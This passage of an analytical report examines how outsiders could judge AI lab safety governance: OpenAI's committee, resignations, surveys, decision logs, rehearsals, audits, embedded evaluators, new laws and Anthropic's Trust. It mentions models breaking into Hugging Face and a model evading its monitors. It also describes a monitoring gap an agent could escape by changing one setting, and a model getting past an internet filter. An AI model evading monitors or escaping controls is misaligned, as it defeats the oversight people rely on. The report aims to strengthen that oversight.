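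The Safety and Security Committee's proceedings are confidential, so it may have acted privately. But a serious inquiry would have to hear from the researchers, who would probably mention the inquiry. Suppose an active committee would leave a public trace within two months 40% of the time, and a passive one 5% of the time. The absence of any trace then lowers the probability that the committee is active from 50% to 39%.

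A finding from the committee would be more informative than one from the Safety Advisory Group, because the internal group would be judging a senior colleague's decision. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes the group's chair in 2025 as a five-year veteran of the company, and Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety was at the meeting where he lost his job. Some directors could also check part of the letter from memory. According to Korbak and colleagues, Balesni discussed his work with board members and understood that senior people supported it.

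The House members also raised a concern that bears more directly on whether the committee can do its job. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every test, which supports the warning but does not confirm that the executives gave that answer.

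Either the executives never passed the warning on, and the committee lacked information it needed, or they did, and outsiders should ask what the committee did about it. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had asked about the committee in its September letter to OpenAI, but companies do not have to answer letters from individual members of Congress.

### David Robinson's resignation

Two days after news of the dismissals, David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced in The Atlantic that he had quit. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. Robinson wanted labs to copy nuclear plants, which use layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security, improving monitoring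 and working more with outside testers.

Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, so he knew a lot about how OpenAI prepared them. He had also led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, and his willingness to criticize a system he had helped build is some evidence that he was sincere. His essay is probably independent of the researchers' letter, which appeared five days later and concerned different events.

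Whether OpenAI takes enough care is a matter of judgment, but the essay also contains a claim that someone could check. 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a detailed Chinese account of the essay, describes a second failure after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. The monitoring system raised an alarm but did not stop the model, and staff ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later. Under the procedure OpenAI adopted in August, staff had 30 minutes after an alert to rule out a real problem or pause the work. If that procedure already applied, staff seem to have broken it within weeks, unless they had first dismissed the alarm as false, and OpenAI's logs would show which happened.

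Robinson concluded that the push for safety would have to come from outside the company. This is striking from someone who helped write its safety rules, but he was not on the Safety and Security Committee and may not have known how the committee used its power.

### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered the report and then added the company's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

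In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams handle separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The dispute is therefore partly about whether people spread across several teams still count as one team. Whether anyone still combines their findings and can argue against a launch matters more for judging OpenAI's governance. The original article said no single team now had a full view of the risks, while OpenAI's reply implies that Jain does.

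The reorganization may even have improved safety work. Staff who work beside the developers can find problems earlier than a separate team that sees the model only at the end. But it may also be harder for them to object to a model their colleagues built. To judge the change, outsiders would need to know how many people worked on these risks before and after the reorganization, and who could send a warning to the committee.

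### What can departures show?

OpenAI has closed several safety teams. The Next Web lists Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness in October 2024, and Mission Alignment in February 2026. But the teams varied in size, and Mission Alignment had only seven members, according to Tech Brew (2026).

Clusters of resignations often look more alarming than they are. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* argued that any one of that summer's senior departures could be normal turnover, but that three within weeks raised a bigger question. In a hypothetical lab with 100 safety staff, 15% of whom leave each year at random times, the chance that at least three will leave in the same month in a given year is 82%. Three leaders leaving together is more surprising because there are fewer leaders, but they may follow one another to a new employer.

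Ordinary turnover is a poor explanation for OpenAI's loss of safety staff in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that August that nearly half of the staff who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. At 15% turnover a year, losing that many would take about four years. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he had doubts before the 2023 board crisis, and that the removal of three safety-minded directors strengthened them. But his count is one critic's estimate, and rivals were recruiting the same people, including Leike, who joined Anthropic.

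No comparable figures on departures of safety staff exist across labs. Comparing labs would require the number of safety staff at each one, how many left, and how many other researchers left over the same period. Even then, a low departure rate could be misleading. Once the most worried people have left, the rest may stay for years because they never shared the worry.

Resignations are also better evidence about managers than about the bodies overseeing them. They would be more useful for judging a committee or trust if departing staff said whether they had raised their concerns with it and what happened next.

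### What could an anonymous survey add?

A survey could reach employees who would never resign in public or speak to a reporter. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, but we cannot tell from a petition whether those who didn't sign disagreed with it or were afraid to sign.

The best questions would be about events that staff had witnessed. A survey could ask whether, in the past year, they had changed or dropped a plan because they expected the safety committee to object. Their answers would be direct evidence of this deterrent effect, which otherwise leaves almost no public trace. The survey could also ask whether staff know how to reach the committee without going through their manager. If hardly any do, the committee probably depends on executives for bad news.

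Low response rates would limit what outsiders could conclude. If half the staff reply and 20% of them report dropping a plan, the true share among all staff could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, because nobody knows how the other half would have answered.

Fear of exposure is also a problem, especially after reports that OpenAI checked people's phones. One solution is to have each person toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell whether a particular "yes" is true. If 60% of the answers are "yes", the coin accounts for about 50 percentage points. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of the staff would truthfully say yes.

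This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 400 respondents, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. For a safety team of 30, it is about 35 points, so the method would reveal very little about the people likely to know the most.

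## What would produce better evidence?

A staff survey can't reveal much about a committee that most staff never meet. Better evidence would have to come from a lab's records, from exercises, and from outsiders working in its offices, and it can be collected without waiting for a crisis.

| Evidence | Main question it helps answer | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete governing agreements | Is the power legally valid? | Anyone, once the company publishes them |
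| Decision log | Does the body act, and does the company then change course? | The body, an auditor or a regulator |
| Rehearsals | Could the body act well and in time? | The body, with an outside organizer |
| Governance audit | Does information reach the body, and do staff follow the rules? | An auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | Does bad news reach the body, and does risk fall? | Groups the lab admits |
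| Safety cases | What did the body know when it decided? | The body, and outsiders if the lab publishes them |

### Complete agreements

Anthropic's stock market listing made its trust agreement public. At OpenAI, the most useful addition would be a definition of the "safety and security decisions" that the Foundation controls, because the company's articles do not define them.

A lab could publish a reassuring agreement and leave a term that limits the body's powers in an unpublished one, such as a voting agreement or a proxy. A signed statement that no other agreement limits those powers would make this much riskier for the lab.

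### A log of decisions

OpenAI could keep a log, with dates, of what its Safety Advisory Group recommended, what the company's leaders decided and how the Safety and Security Committee responded. Every quarter, the company would publish how many decisions reached the committee and how many the committee approved unchanged, approved with conditions, delayed or refused. The company would release the details a year or two later, when they would be less useful to competitors and hackers.

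The most valuable entry would be management's own plan, written down before the committee saw it, because that is the closest thing to a record of what the company would have done without the committee. To make later changes detectable, the company could publish a cryptographic hash of the plan the same day. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from a file, and changing even one word of the plan would produce a different code.

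Managers could still keep awkward decisions away from the committee, but a list of every major release and training run would show which ones it never reviewed. Staged refusals are harder to catch, although an auditor could compare the recorded plan with what managers were telling their staff that week.

The auditor could check a random sample of entries rather than the whole log. Suppose a log has 20 entries and managers have falsified four. Checking three entries gives a 51% chance of finding at least one false entry, and checking eight gives a 90% chance. But even an accurate log would omit plans that managers dropped because they expected a refusal, so outsiders would still need to ask staff about those.

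### Rehearsals

OpenAI can cut off a training job within 35 seconds of a halt order, but there is no public figure for how long its committee would take to decide whether to issue one.

A rehearsal could measure how a lab's safety committee responds to a warning. An outside organizer might tell the members on a Saturday evening that a model due for release on Tuesday seems able to evade its monitors. The chief executive, following a script, recommends going ahead, and the test report leaves out one important result. The organizer records how long the members take to assemble, what information they request, whether they notice the missing result, and whether they consult anyone outside management. In some rehearsals the alarm should be false, so that a committee can't pass by always refusing to approve the release.

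Rehearsals mainly show whether the body has the information and skill to use its power. They are weaker evidence that it would use that power in a real dispute, because nobody loses money when it refuses an imaginary release. A failure is therefore more informative than a pass. If OpenAI's board had rehearsed firing a chief executive before 2023, it might have discovered that it had no plan for keeping the staff.

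Rehearsals can happen every quarter, unlike crises. Ten passes in a row would take two and a half years and put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 26% for the kinds of failure a rehearsal can expose.

The organizer should choose both the scenario and the date, to prevent the lab from coaching the members or picking an easy scenario. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a similar arrangement for surprise inspections, in which a lab knows that an inspection will happen within an agreed period but not when. Nuclear and food inspectors already work this way.

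### Auditing governance

Model tests measure what a model can do. A governance audit would examine whether the results reached the people who needed them, whether those people could get independent advice, and whether the company then followed its rules.

Illinois will soon require something close to this under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. California and New York have no such rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the audit report must cover the developer's internal controls and governance as well as its compliance, and the developer must publish a summary and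 a redacted copy within 30 days. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

The audit checks compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks, but each developer writes its own framework, so a lab that promises little can pass easily. The auditor must have proven competence in frontier model safety, which is a different skill from finding out whether directors defer to a chief executive. OpenAI has endorsed a California bill on standards for AI auditors, and such standards could include experience investigating boards.

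Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalties are also small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, which is about $3 million every 24 minutes. The published report will probably influence a lab more than the fine will.

A lab could start before 2028. Anthropic's trustees can already request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and they could also ask for an audit of how they themselves receive information.

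### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator works in a lab's offices with access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues describe the first trial, in March 2026, when one person from METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The system covered only activity labeled as coming from the Claude Code tool, so an agent could escape monitoring by changing a single setting. Another fault had left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day of hearing about it.

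OpenAI agreed in November to host four groups, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's tests catch deception and manipulation. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

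All four assessments concern models and safeguards, so they are mostly evidence about whether risk falls. They could also produce unusually good evidence about governance, because each serious finding has a date and an author outside the company. An observer could trace who in the company learned of the finding, when, and what they did. Charnock and colleagues recommend that serious or unresolved findings go to a body such as OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's Trust. If evaluators reported how many findings they had sent to that body and how many days each reply took, outsiders would learn more about OpenAI's committee than its members have revealed in two years.

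The evidence outside evaluators can produce depends heavily on their terms of access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September promise of access like an employee's. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This would seriously hinder the study of governance, where much of the evidence is what people remember from meetings. But Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and repeated refusals on one subject would be informative. OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

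A lab can also choose when to invite evaluators, and will be tempted to invite them when it expects good results. Giving evaluators continuous access removes that choice. Each American nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors, and a federal regulator keeps staff inside banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Evaluators who stay for years may grow too friendly with the people they assess, so Charnock et al. suggest having the evaluators' colleagues from outside the lab check their findings.

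### What the law already compels

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they govern its use, and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. This weakens one of the signs used above to judge policy changes. Before 2026, a lab that announced it was loosening its policy was choosing to risk criticism, but now it may only be obeying the law.

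Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The public sees little of this. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary that combines and anonymizes the incident reports, so readers won't know which lab had which incident.

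The part of SB 53 most relevant to governance is its protection for whistleblowers. The law covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report dangers. The company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, which will make it harder for directors to claim they weren't told. At OpenAI, though, the chair of the safety committee sits only on the Foundation's board, so the law may not entitle him to the reports.

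The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assign oversight of severe risks to a suitable body, such as a board committee, and to have qualified outsiders test their models. Under the code, one sign of a healthy culture is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns. Signatories send their detailed reports to the EU's AI Office, which could ask how often the oversight body has raised objections. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company applies both the Californian and the European rules.

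Since listing its shares, Anthropic has had further duties under American securities rules. It must announce within four business days when a director joins or leaves, disclose changes to its charter and bylaws, and report each year how often the board met and which directors missed more than a quarter of their meetings. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations or policies, the company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director wrote about it. A director could still avoid this rule by giving another reason for leaving. The rule also doesn't cover trustees, who are not directors, so a trustee could resign in protest without the company having to explain why.

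### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries rely on safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for training runs but doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries, because each new level of capability brings behavior that nobody predicted. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which models misbehave.

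The main benefit of a safety case to someone judging a committee is that it records what information the members had. Suppose the case for continuing a run depends on a filter that blocks internet access, and a model later gets through the filter. An investigator could use the document to check whether anyone had tested the filter and whether the committee had asked about testing. Without it, the people involved could remember the earlier discussion in self-serving ways.

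The people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, so they may gather only favorable evidence. A committee could counter this by paying a second team to write the strongest case against proceeding.

### Public ratings

The best-known public rating of the labs is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, each deciding how to weigh the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

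Governance and accountability is one of the six areas and has four indicators. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. None of the other five companies did better than a D-. Anthropic also had the highest overall grade, a C+.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the experts based these grades largely on public policies, research and company disclosures, plus a survey that only five of the nine companies answered. The institute advises several companies to publish a full safety framework and governance structure, and lists this among improvements that need "relatively modest effort". A company could raise its grade by publishing these documents without changing how it makes decisions.

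Evidence collection also ended on June 3, 2026, before outsiders could read Anthropic's trust agreement or knew about the founders' share, and before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's B and OpenAI's C therefore don't reflect these facts. The grades are fair evidence of how open the companies are, but they hardly help distinguish a committee that would refuse a release from one that would not.

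The experts' comments are more useful than the letter grades. The experts recommend that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, and they could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement. An index could produce more findings like these by grading only what a company has done, such as how it responded to its last three adverse test results.

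### Secrecy, cost and box-ticking

Labs have some good reasons for secrecy. Details of a weak safeguard help attackers, and Charnock and colleagues warn that courts may be able to demand board minutes once a company has shared them with evaluators. Publicity can also make committee members less frank. The Federal Reserve agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after a delay, and the scholars Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then voiced less disagreement. This is a reason to publish discussions much later or never, but not to delay publishing counts and outcomes or to hide whether a committee has met.

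Cost is a weaker objection for the largest labs. Apollo Research's whole assessment will take 24 person-months, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. It is harder to find people who understand both frontier models and institutions and who do not work for a lab. Evaluators already have too few staff for continuous work at every company, so a lab's committee might do better to start with a log it can keep itself.

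The most serious objection is that a governance audit could become a box-ticking exercise. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible had treated it as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was safe. People could easily treat a governance audit the same way. The best protection is to prefer evidence that could show the mechanism failing, and to be suspicious if it never does. For example, if a committee passes every rehearsal, the rehearsals probably need to be harder.

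### A scorecard for Anthropic's Trust

The scorecard below lists dated predictions for testing whether Anthropic's trustees decide for themselves or defer to the founders. Each ratio compares how likely an event is if the trustees decide for themselves with how likely it is if they defer, based on rough guesses. A ratio above 1 favors independence.

| Prediction | Deadline | What would count against it | Ratio if it comes true | Ratio if it does not |
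|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four of the Trust's board seats are filled | June 30, 2027 | A vacancy on that date | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| The trustees request an outside review that the safety policy did not already require | September 30, 2027 | No public sign of such a request | 3.3 | 0.59 |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic report that a serious finding reached the trustees and got a response | December 31, 2027 | No such report, or a finding that never reached them | 4 | 0.67 |
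| The Trust's commentary in the 2027 public benefit report names a decision it advised against | December 31, 2027 | A commentary with no disagreement, or none at all | 10 | 0.82 |
| No trustee or Trust-elected director takes a job at Anthropic | December 31, 2027 | Another move like Cuéllar's | 1.2 | 0.25 |

An observer who began with even odds that the trustees are independent would put the probability at 25% after the appointments and departures examined earlier. If the trustees fill their seats in 2027 and nobody takes a job at the company, but the other three predictions fail, the probability falls to 17%. Such a year would count slightly against the Trust because independent trustees would have had several chances to act in ways the public could see. If they also requested an outside review, the probability would instead rise to a little over 50%.

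The second and third predictions overlap, since trustees who are interested in outside assessments are more likely to make both come true. If both did, a cautious observer might count only the larger ratio. The ratio of 10 should apply only if the company lost something because of the disputed decision, since a harmless disagreement would be easy to stage.

None of the five is a live test, because nobody can schedule one. But observers can agree now on what to look for if a competitor releases a stronger model while Anthropic's directors have doubts about their own company's model. They would want to know what the managers proposed, when the four directors heard about it, and whether the release date moved afterwards.
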